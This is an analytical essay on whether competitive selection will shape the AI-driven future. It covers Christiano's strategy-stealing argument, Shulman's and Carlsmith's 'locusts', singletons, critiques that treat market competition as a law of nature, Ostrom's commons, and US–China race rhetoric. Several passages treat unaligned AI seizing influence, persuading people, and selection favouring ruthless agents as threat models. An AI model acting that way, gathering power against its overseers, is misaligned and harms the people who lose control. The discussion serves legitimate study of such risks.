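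Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, is more optimistic. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos. The movement claims that thermodynamics favours whatever captures and uses more energy, that civilisation should therefore grow as fast as it can, and that attempts to stop this will fail. Its founding texts express no special loyalty to biological life. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) cites the movement with approval, expects humans to benefit. Those who welcome the process therefore disagree about who will survive to enjoy it.

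Whether competition will produce a certain world is a separate question from whether that world would be good. Spiegelman's shrunken molecule beat its ancestor in the test tube, but that is no reason to prefer it, and disliking a forecast doesn't make it false. Hanson expects our descendants to be poor but thinks many of their lives would be well worth living. The accelerationists campaign against AI regulation, which would be a waste of effort if they were sure that regulation couldn't slow anything down.

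Some people have taken it on faith that what wins will also be good. Carlsmith mentions the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw evolution as a movement towards God. In Carlsmith's telling, Teilhard dismissed the idea that an asteroid might wipe out humanity because the story plainly wasn't heading that way.

A more sober hope is that some good things will survive competition because they are useful. Even a civilisation that cares only about expansion has to build spaceships and solve new problems, so it would keep getting cleverer. Carlsmith thinks it possible that every mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious. If so, Bostrom's society without conscious beings couldn't arise. Carlsmith is less hopeful about kindness, because an agent can gain by cooperating with its equals without being kind to the weak. He also doubts that efficient things are always beautiful, and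 gives missiles as a counterexample.

### Copying the winner's strategy

The most direct challenge to the forecast is that people who value something besides winning can compete in the same way as people who don't. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from an argument about board games. In a game such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and "capture a similar amount of flexible influence".

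Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Christiano, building on an argument by Jessica Taylor, divides the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry all hundred parties can expect equal shares, so people can expect to keep 99 per cent. This holds even if people are no kinder, wiser or better coordinated than the AI, and seek power just as it does, differing only in what they finally use it for.

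Christiano used the assumption to find out where it might fail, and he listed many exceptions. People may not know how to build AI that pursues their goals as effectively as unaligned AI pursues its own. People have bodies that need air and food, so an opponent can threaten them in ways that wouldn't work on software. AI systems may be better at persuading people than people are at persuading AI systems. Many people also care mostly about the next few decades, and those who spend their resources now will have less influence later. In the comments on the essay, he added that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

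Wei Dai raised a deeper problem there: people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI assistant that does only what its user can understand won't match a rival with subtler plans. An assistant that acts on what the user would want after long reflection can compete, but the user has to trust it a great deal. Christiano thought an assistant could gather resources on a user's behalf while leaving the user in control of them. The two exchanged many comments without settling what "in control" would mean.

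The symmetry also requires that the parties are dividing a fixed total. In a game adapted from one in the debate that followed, a careful group values its own victory at 10, a reckless rival's victory at 7 (because people would survive it) and the destruction of everything at 0. The rival values its own victory at 10 and anything else at 0. Either side can attempt a takeover that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise destroys everything, and the careful group moves first. If the careful group waits, the rival will gamble, because it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 from a takeover attempt and only 5 from an even contest.

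| What the careful group does | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Attempts the takeover itself | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Waits, and the rival attempts it | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 |
| Surrenders | 7 |

The careful group does best to surrender because it cares about the ruin that its rival ignores. It would have had just as good a chance of winning if it had copied the rival's strategy.

### What it costs to carry a value

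Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies the long-term future, applied the idea of copying to Hanson's frontier. He compared a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives to one, the Locusts, that wants only to spread. The first civilisation can send out the same probes as the Locusts, expand just as fast, and begin creating happy lives only when there is nowhere left to go. Its probes need one extra instruction. Because any probe would already hold a vast store of technical knowledge, Shulman guesses that the instruction would add perhaps a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the civilisation would fall about a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts.

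Accidents such as collisions and uneven distances between stars would outweigh a disadvantage this small. Similarly, in population genetics, chance outweighs selection when a trait reduces fitness by much less than one divided by the population size.

The case changes completely if holding the value costs something in every generation. Suppose two groups start with equal shares, and one grows slightly more slowly because of what it values:

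| Growth lost in each generation | Share after 100 generations | Share after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None until the competition ends | 50% | 50% |
| One part in a trillion | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 47.5% | 27% |
| 1% | 27% | 0.004% |

The main question is whether a value uses resources continually or only when its holder spends them on it. Someone who wants there to be many happy people a billion years from now can postpone that spending, but a refusal to lie matters in every negotiation, and keeping living people fed and safe takes resources all the time. If consciousness takes extra computing power, a conscious mind needs that extra power at every step. Spiegelman's molecules had a similar continual disadvantage, since each useless gene delayed every copy. The side-constraints in Hendrycks's story are mostly of this kind too, so Shulman's argument gives much more reason to expect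 people's distant hopes to survive than their scruples.

The number of generations also matters. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, where colonists make many short hops and selection has many chances to act, with a model where they make a few very long hops. Shulman adds that the universe's expansion puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. If it had no end, even a difference of a trillionth would eventually decide the outcome.

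Postponing the pursuit of a value is safe only if the value lasts until then. Shulman expects it to last, because computers can compare several copies of an instruction and correct errors. Hanson agreed that colonists could compete hard first and enjoy their resources later, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. A probe can be built with both, but a human society that behaved like Locusts for a thousand generations might forget that it had meant to stop.

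### When the rival enjoys the fight

Carlsmith accepts much of this but thinks *Meditations on Moloch* conflates two problems that need different solutions. The first is the ordinary multipolar trap, such as an arms race, which everyone involved would like to end. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people reach the agreements needed to end such traps. The second, harder problem is a competitor whose values give it an advantage and who doesn't want to stop competing.

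His main example is again the locusts, a power that wants only to consume and expand. In this example, burning an entire galaxy for fuel would get probes to the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. A civilisation that wanted the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, would hate to do this. The locusts wouldn't mind, and there is nothing to offer them in return for stopping. After a billion light years they would be ten million light years ahead, about four times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Their rivals could burn galaxies too, but would then have fewer left to use.

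Shulman replies that both sides would burn resources early on, when speed wins a great deal, and that the patient civilisation would stop once little was left to claim. How much this would save depends on the physics of space travel and on whether a galaxy is easy to defend once somebody holds it. If holding it takes constant military spending, the disadvantage of having other values returns in every generation. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in most respects, and so estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. This is a guess, as the reader more or less said, but it shows how much the bleakest forecast depends on engineering questions that nobody can answer yet.

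Carlsmith also admits that his choice of example is slightly unfair. Among all possible sets of values there will surely be one that beats any other in some contest, but real competition may never produce it. There may not even be a single most competitive type, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Still, values can drift towards the locusts' in small steps, because an agent that comes to love power for its own sake may pursue it more single-mindedly than one that wants it as a means to something else.

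### One authority over everything

Bostrom proposes changing which traits succeed. If holding a value slows growth by 1 per cent per generation, a tax that slows everyone else by the same amount removes the disadvantage. A country that imposed the tax alone would fall behind the others, so Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading for a terrible outcome, only a singleton can change its course. A singleton is a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. Alexander's Gardener is one version, and Hendrycks's AI Leviathan might become another if its members kept cooperating.

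Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce, so a singleton needn't be a dictator. This breadth makes the idea less frightening but also less informative. If any arrangement that reliably controls competition everywhere counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can control competition everywhere is true almost by definition. The important question is how much power the arrangement has to concentrate. The norm against conquest concentrated very little power, though it has never been secure enough to meet Bostrom's definition.

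Carlsmith acknowledges the dangers of going further. He compares a power that stops rivals from arising to Cronus, the Titan who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Such a power might become totalitarian, or incompetent and stagnant, like a monopoly that keeps newcomers out. It would also need extraordinary foresight, because competition can start again among its own officials and factions. Hanson has come to worry about too little selection, and suggests on his blog that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless they find better ways to adapt than "mass death and fragmentation".

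As a rough comparison, suppose a singleton would preserve everything of value if it went well and nothing if it went badly. It would then be worth creating only if its chance of going well were greater than the share of value that would survive free competition. A singleton with a 70 per cent chance of going well would be worth creating if 10 per cent of value would survive competition, but not if 80 per cent would. It would also have to stay good. If it had a 1 per cent risk per century of falling permanently into the hands of a tyrant, the chance of this happening would be about 10 per cent within a thousand years and 63 per cent within ten thousand.

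Narrower powers would carry less of this risk. Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested banning only locusts and leaving all other values free to compete. Carlsmith thought this would help if locusts really were the only serious problem, though one would have to check the other exceptions first. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least to guard against values of that kind. When another listener said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he didn't disagree. The main difference is that a democracy can amend a law after seeing how it works, whereas nobody could recall a probe that had left at close to the speed of light.

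## The charge that a human arrangement is presented as a law of nature

Naturalisation is the mistake of presenting a human arrangement as a fact of nature, and critics have found it in theories of competition since soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Hanson's account of space colonisation shows how the mistake could arise. His colonists use up each star system because whoever gets there first keeps it. Hanson openly lists this property rule among his assumptions. If he had left it out, readers might have thought that evolution alone would bring this future about.

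### From English society to nature and back

Karl Marx was amused when he reread Darwin. In his *Letter to Friedrich Engels, June 18, 1862*, published in 1913, he wrote that Darwin had rediscovered English society "among the beasts and plants", with its division of labour, competition and new markets. He also thought Darwin had misused Malthus, whose theory relied on people multiplying faster than the plants and animals they eat.

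Engels made this charge in a November 1875 letter to the Russian socialist Pyotr Lavrov, published in English in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1875* (Engels, 1936). He wrote that Darwin had taken Hobbes's war of every man against every man, the economists' theory of competition and Malthus's theory of population, and applied them to living nature. According to Engels, other writers then transferred the same theories back from nature to history and claimed to have proved that they were "eternal laws of human society".

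Darwin's theory isn't weakened by having borrowed an idea from economics, because biologists have since confirmed natural selection with evidence that doesn't depend on economics. The mistake is to treat that biological evidence as support for claims about the economy. Evidence about finches can't show that the same process governs firms, so someone has to check that firms meet Lewontin's conditions.

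Engels added that animals at most gather what they need, whereas people produce it. He thought that once a society produces luxuries, its members struggle over enjoyment and development instead of bare survival, and categories taken from the animal kingdom no longer apply. But he too believed that competition compels people, under a law that would end when capitalism did. In the same letter, he wrote that capitalist society is forced "by the law of its own existence" to keep increasing production.

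The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the charge a detailed history in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that governments had deliberately built the free market in nineteenth-century Britain. The Poor Law of 1834, for example, aimed to stop relief for able-bodied people outside the workhouse, so that they had to work for whatever wage they could get. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," he wrote. By the second half he meant that factory laws, trade unions and tariffs then arose without a common plan, as different groups tried to protect themselves from the market. Historians have disputed parts of this account, since many English people worked for wages long before 1834. Still, it describes the fourth premise of the selection argument failing repeatedly, as people outside the competition changed what succeeded in it.

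Ellen Meiksins Wood, a Marxist historian, asked where the compulsion to compete came from. In *The Origin of Capitalism* (1999), she distinguished a market that offers opportunities from one that people have to take part in. People had traded for thousands of years without having to match the most efficient producer. She traced the compulsion to the English countryside, where many tenants came to lease land at rents that followed the market.

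Suppose a tenant makes £50 a year before rent, and a neighbour with better methods could make £60 on the same land. If the lease goes to the highest bidder, the neighbour can offer £51, and the tenant has to improve the farm or leave it. If custom fixes the rent at £20 and protects the tenant's right to stay, he keeps both the farm and £30 a year, however well the neighbour does. The land and the farmers are the same in both cases, but only the competitive lease selects against the less productive farmer. Wood's history therefore supports the mechanism in the selection argument but implies that it is not universal.

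Roberto Mangabeira Unger, a Brazilian legal theorist, also made this charge against Marxists. In *False Necessity* (1987), he objected to theories in which history offers a short list of complete systems, such as feudalism and capitalism, each with its own laws. He thought people could remake institutions piece by piece, and that a market economy could take many legal forms. Arrangements also differ in how easily people can challenge them in ordinary life, and the hardest to challenge look most like facts of nature. Engels is open to this criticism because he saw socialist revolution as the only way out of capitalism's crises.

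### Strawberries and corporations

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang is the best-known critic to connect fears of AI with capitalism. Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argued that technologists find this plausible because they already know organisations that behave this way. He wrote that a superintelligence might take almost any form, but that Silicon Valley imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism".

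Chiang attributes these fears to unconscious projection. He rejects the idea that technology companies spread them to distract people from the companies' own conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg would then have been the loudest voice, and he was rather complacent. Chiang doesn't discuss natural selection or claim that anyone has mistaken capitalism for a law of nature. But his complaint resembles Marx's joke about Darwin, since in both cases someone sees their own society's economy in an unfamiliar creature.

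Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) is a direct reply to Chiang. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody thinks this proves that fusion power is impossible. He also objects that the worry about AI started with people such as Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and not in Silicon Valley. One reader answered that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and using AI to illustrate them. That is mostly true, but Chiang did write that sincere fears needn't "reflect a real threat", so Alexander was answering a claim Chiang had made.

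In the same reply, Alexander groups evolution, capitalism and politics together as processes that relentlessly optimise for something other than what people value. Engels would have been suspicious of this grouping. Alexander's example is Facebook, whose staff know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A law can change a company's incentives, so the comparison with evolution doesn't commit him to thinking Facebook's behaviour is fixed. He also warns against taking the comparison too far.

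Chiang's remedy is harder to reconcile with his diagnosis. He wants companies to have a moment of insight and rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it. Yet he also says that capitalism doesn't reward managers for insight and teaches them to replace their own judgement with "whatever the market decides". If so, a company that had this insight alone might lose to competitors that didn't. He seems to have moved towards this view later. According to a summary of his more recent arguments about AI on the trade site NAB Amplify, he regards the economy as a treadmill of our own making. We can leave it only if we all agree that we want to, which is much the same position that Steve's neighbours on the lake were in.

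### Where the race came from

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, with older roots in eugenics and Russian Cosmism. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI comes from Anglo-American eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement, and that its talk of safety helps it evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols can be written.

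This is a claim about motives and origins. If it is right, the competition began because particular people wanted to build AGI, and the first premise of the selection argument, that several actors compete for something they need, became true of AGI only recently. The competition could still continue if the ideas lost their appeal. A company founded by believers may carry on because it has customers, shareholders and rivals.

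The label has also drawn criticism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. This matters for the selection argument. Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander all discuss where competition leads, but Hanson expects many poor lives to be worth living, while Alexander wants a machine to end the competition.

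A passage in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* comes closer to this charge. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that talk of AGI gives AI "a veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. This, it argues, gives governments an excuse to do nothing, "as though the race to create AGI has its own momentum". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) similarly objects to treating superintelligence as destiny, because the question of how to control it then displaces questions about democracy, the environment and corporate accountability. Both criticisms concern how people use the forecast rather than whether it is accurate. In a market with several well-funded laboratories, another company may well build AGI if one declines to.

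Critics who discuss Moloch or Hendrycks by name mostly make other objections. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. *Rat King 1518*, an essay on Alexander's Moloch, takes its evidence from biology. It questions whether Moloch can be separated so neatly from humanity, and argues that successful coordination can be as bad as failure. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus in their nests, feed it and protect it from disease. The colony thrives, but on the essay's interpretation, the ants take all the extra food and the fungus hardly reproduces sexually any more. A society could likewise escape every multipolar trap through an arrangement that exploits some of its members. The essay adds that the living world hasn't collapsed into endless overexploitation, so people may be able to learn from it how to restrain Moloch.

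### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's

Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) is the best test of the charge, because someone has checked its argument against real commons. Hardin, an ecologist, imagined a pasture open to all. Each herdsman who adds an animal gets the whole profit from it, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone. So they all keep adding animals until the pasture is useless. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," he wrote. His main concern was population growth, and he recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

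The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected real cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). One was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Its families owned their gardens, grainfields and hay meadows privately but shared the high summer pasture. The articles that residents signed in 1483 to regulate the common land kept newcomers from acquiring grazing rights just by buying property. A rule of 1517, which the village still enforced more than four centuries later, forbade anyone to send more cows to the pasture than he could feed through the winter.

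The rule works because cheating is hard to hide. A family can keep only as many cows as its winter hay will feed. The cows all go up the mountain together, and the villagers count them then, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. An official can fine anyone who exceeds their quota and keep half the money. The villagers have as much reason to add a cow as Hardin's herdsmen did, but they also have a rule, a way to check it and an official who gains from enforcing it.

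From long-lived cases like this one, and from failures such as overcrowded Turkish fisheries, Ostrom drew eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors, who are users themselves or answer to them, check how people behave.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
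6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small organisations work within larger ones.

Hardin's deduction was valid for a pasture without rules, but he wrote as though a commons had to be that kind of pasture. In 1998 he admitted that his biggest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". His error is a clear case of naturalisation, and the correction limited his claim to unmanaged commons. Ostrom chose many of her cases because the commons had lasted, so they prove that ruin is avoidable but are weak evidence of how often people avoid it.

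Rivals such as AI companies or the United States and China lack much of what made Törbel work. The villagers knew each other, expected their grandchildren to share the pasture and couldn't easily move their business elsewhere. But several of the principles don't depend on friendship. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so it is fairly clear whose agreement would matter most, though models that anyone can download make the boundary less clear. Monitoring is harder because training runs are much less visible than grazing cattle, so Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside each company could be very useful. The seventh principle isn't met as long as competition law obstructs an agreement to slow down.

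Penalties are a bigger difficulty. Nobody can fine China or the United States the way a village can give a family a small fine for its first extra cow. States can answer a violation by withholding chips or suspending their own side of a bargain, and rivals without a shared community have usually enforced arms control this way. This works best when both sides expect to go on dealing with each other. No family in Törbel expected one good summer to win it the whole mountain for ever, but some people expect the first country to build superintelligence to gain permanent dominance. A rival that believes this thinks it is in the last round, so the threat of losing cooperation later will not deter it.

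Ostrom and four colleagues addressed the problem of scale in "Revisiting the Commons" (1999), warning that people who ruined a local resource could once move to another, but that there is only one globe to experiment with. Törbel had an outlet, since many of its young people emigrated, and its rules had centuries to improve. An agreement on AI would have to work much sooner, and perhaps without a serious failure to learn from.

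### Talk of a race

If people can make the rules of a competition, they can also create the competition, perhaps by talking about it. "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, considers the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

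The Cold War shows how talk of a race might help to cause one. In the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had used satellite photographs to estimate that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had built more long-range land-based missiles than the Americans. Talk of a race wasn't the only cause, since the armed services wanted the missiles and the two countries were already enemies.

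Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the idea to China in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. On this account, the real race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh describes China's strategy as long-term development.

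Some of the people who tell the story profit from it. American companies have cited the threat of China in asking for power stations, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation, arguing that otherwise, in OpenAI's words quoted by The Wire China, "America loses". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the same message through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes that the arms-race framing has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

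This is good evidence that race talk has affected American policy, but weaker evidence that it creates a rival. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, years of American race talk had not produced the Chinese race that the self-fulfilling argument warns of. The story of a Chinese rival also has some basis in fact. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in 2025 that it was aiming for superintelligence.

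The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two real and barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he thinks the race between the countries largely explains why Washington leaves the companies alone, so an agreement with China has to come first. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account suggests almost the opposite, that the companies' race came first and the story about China protects it. If he is right, the United States could regulate its companies now and lose little, but if Ferguson is right, doing so would be a serious risk. Better evidence about what the Chinese government is trying to build would do a lot to settle the matter.

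### Thin ice

People worried about AI have also made a version of this argument. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, published "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" in 2022. She was puzzled that so many people feared AI would kill everyone, yet so few had seriously considered building it more slowly. They tended to say that slowing down was impossible because of an arms race, or that it would require something like a world government.

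Grace answered with a list of technologies that people have restrained in spite of their value. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against a dangerous strep infection for decades, which also shows that restraint can do harm. She was especially struck that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. This is a good counterexample to the strong reading, but the advantage would take at least twenty years to appear, because the children would have to grow up. An AI system can bring in money or find a military target within months of its release, so the pressure to build it is more immediate.

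She also questioned whether AI is an arms race. In a 2023 article for Time, she compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but anyone who sprints might break the ice under everyone.

A small model shows when she is right. Suppose two rivals can each walk or sprint, and each sprinter has an independent 20 per cent chance of breaking the ice, which leaves both rivals with 0. If the ice holds, the first to reach the riches gets 10 and the second gets *L*. A lone sprinter then arrives first, but if both walk or both sprint, each has an even chance of arriving first. If the other rival walks, sprinting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and walking is worth (10 + *L*)/2. If the other rival sprints, sprinting is worth 0.64 × (10 + *L*)/2 and walking is worth 0.8*L*.

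| Value of arriving second (*L*) | Best choice if the rival walks | Best choice if the rival sprints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sprint (8 against 7.5) | Sprint (4.8 against 4.0) |
| 6.4 | Walk (8.2 against 8) | Sprint (5.2 against 5.1) |
| 8 | Walk (9 against 8) | Walk (6.4 against 5.8) |

When *L* is below 6, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both rivals sprint whatever they expect each other to do. When *L* is above about 6.7, neither has any reason to sprint, so there is no race. Their expectations about each other matter only in the narrow range between these values.

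Race talk can therefore do harm in two ways. It can persuade a country that its rival is sprinting, which changes the best choice only in the middle range. It can also make second place look worse than it is. Marc Andreessen's warning, quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" is a claim about *L*. A government that lowered its estimate of *L* from 8 to 5 because of that warning would start to sprint even if it were sure that China was walking. But the claim might be correct. Somebody who expects a Chinese victory to mean permanent tyranny has a reason to put *L* low, and answering them requires an argument about how bad second place would be, which calling the race a story doesn't provide.

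### What the proponents can say

Proponents of the selection argument can fairly say that it is conditional and that they propose institutional remedies. Alexander's trap arises only when coordination is insufficient, and Hendrycks asks for regulation and treaties. Much of the critics' own material supports them. Wood's tenants had to compete once their rents followed the market, and Polanyi's workers needed factory laws to protect them. Some writers on the left have combined the two views. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* presents a socialist magazine's article that takes the danger of extinction seriously, and regrets that the left mostly isn't engaging with AI.

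They can also point out that non-capitalist states have raced. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," Stalin told Soviet factory managers in 1931, and he warned that the country would be crushed unless it caught up within ten years. To catch up, his government gave up many constraints, including any concern for the millions who starved. The Soviet Union and China, both communist, later armed against each other and fought on their border in 1969, which can't be explained as a response to capitalist enemies. So a critic who blames ruinous competition on capitalism alone has too narrow an explanation. Wendt's criticism of Waltz avoids this problem because it treats rivalry among states as also made by people.

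Another reply is that a contingent arrangement may be very hard to change. Glasses easily correct short sight, even though it is partly genetic, but nobody could undo the division of the world into sovereign states by next year, even though it is only a few centuries old. Knowing that people made a system therefore doesn't help much in estimating how long it would take to unmake, and with AI there may be little time. Critics who discuss only the history leave out the most practical part of the question. Ostrom is more useful here than Marx or Polanyi because she describes which rules worked and who enforced them.

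Finally, predicting an outcome doesn't mean endorsing it. Alexander and Hendrycks both want to prevent what they predict, though the accelerationists welcome it. But even a well-meant warning may lead a developer to drop precautions early, as Anthropic's loosened pledge suggests. If the warning names a rule that would change the outcome, readers can work towards that rule instead.

### Which passages the charge fits

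One test is whether a passage names something people could change to reverse its prediction. The essay by Mechanize's founders fails because, on their account, people's choices make no difference. Accelerationist appeals to thermodynamics also fail. So does Perry Metzger's comparison of Darwinian evolution to gravity, because gravity always pulls, while selection can favour any trait, depending on what the selectors reward.

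The charge applies to some of the best-known parts of Alexander's essay, but not to most of it. He says that people can alter incentives, much as they dig canals, and he declines to equate Moloch with capitalism. But when he adopts Land's picture of a force that defeats every local garden, he gives up on all institutions short of a superintelligence. Readers who remember Moloch better than the canals will conclude that no human institution can restrain competition. His examples also encourage this reading, since he lists underpaid garment workers alongside starving rats, although a minimum wage could help only the workers.

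The charge largely doesn't apply to Dafoe, who limits his claim to conditions that may not hold, or to Hanson, who states his assumptions about property and coordination. It also doesn't apply to Harris, or to Lo and Zhao, because anyone who dislikes their selection rules can replace them and recalculate. Nor does it apply to the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", since they described the pressure on their companies in order to ask a government to change it.

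Hendrycks is the most mixed case. His policy proposals imply that people can change how AI developers compete, but his vocabulary can suggest that this competition is a law of nature. When he calls industrial AI development natural selection, he is describing choices that managers, customers and investors make under pressure from markets shaped by laws. The term is defensible, but it obscures the fact that these people could choose differently if the rules were different. If a developer reads that customers can't see how an agent got its results, rather than that nature favours ruthless agents, the developer may look for a way to show them instead of a way to survive.
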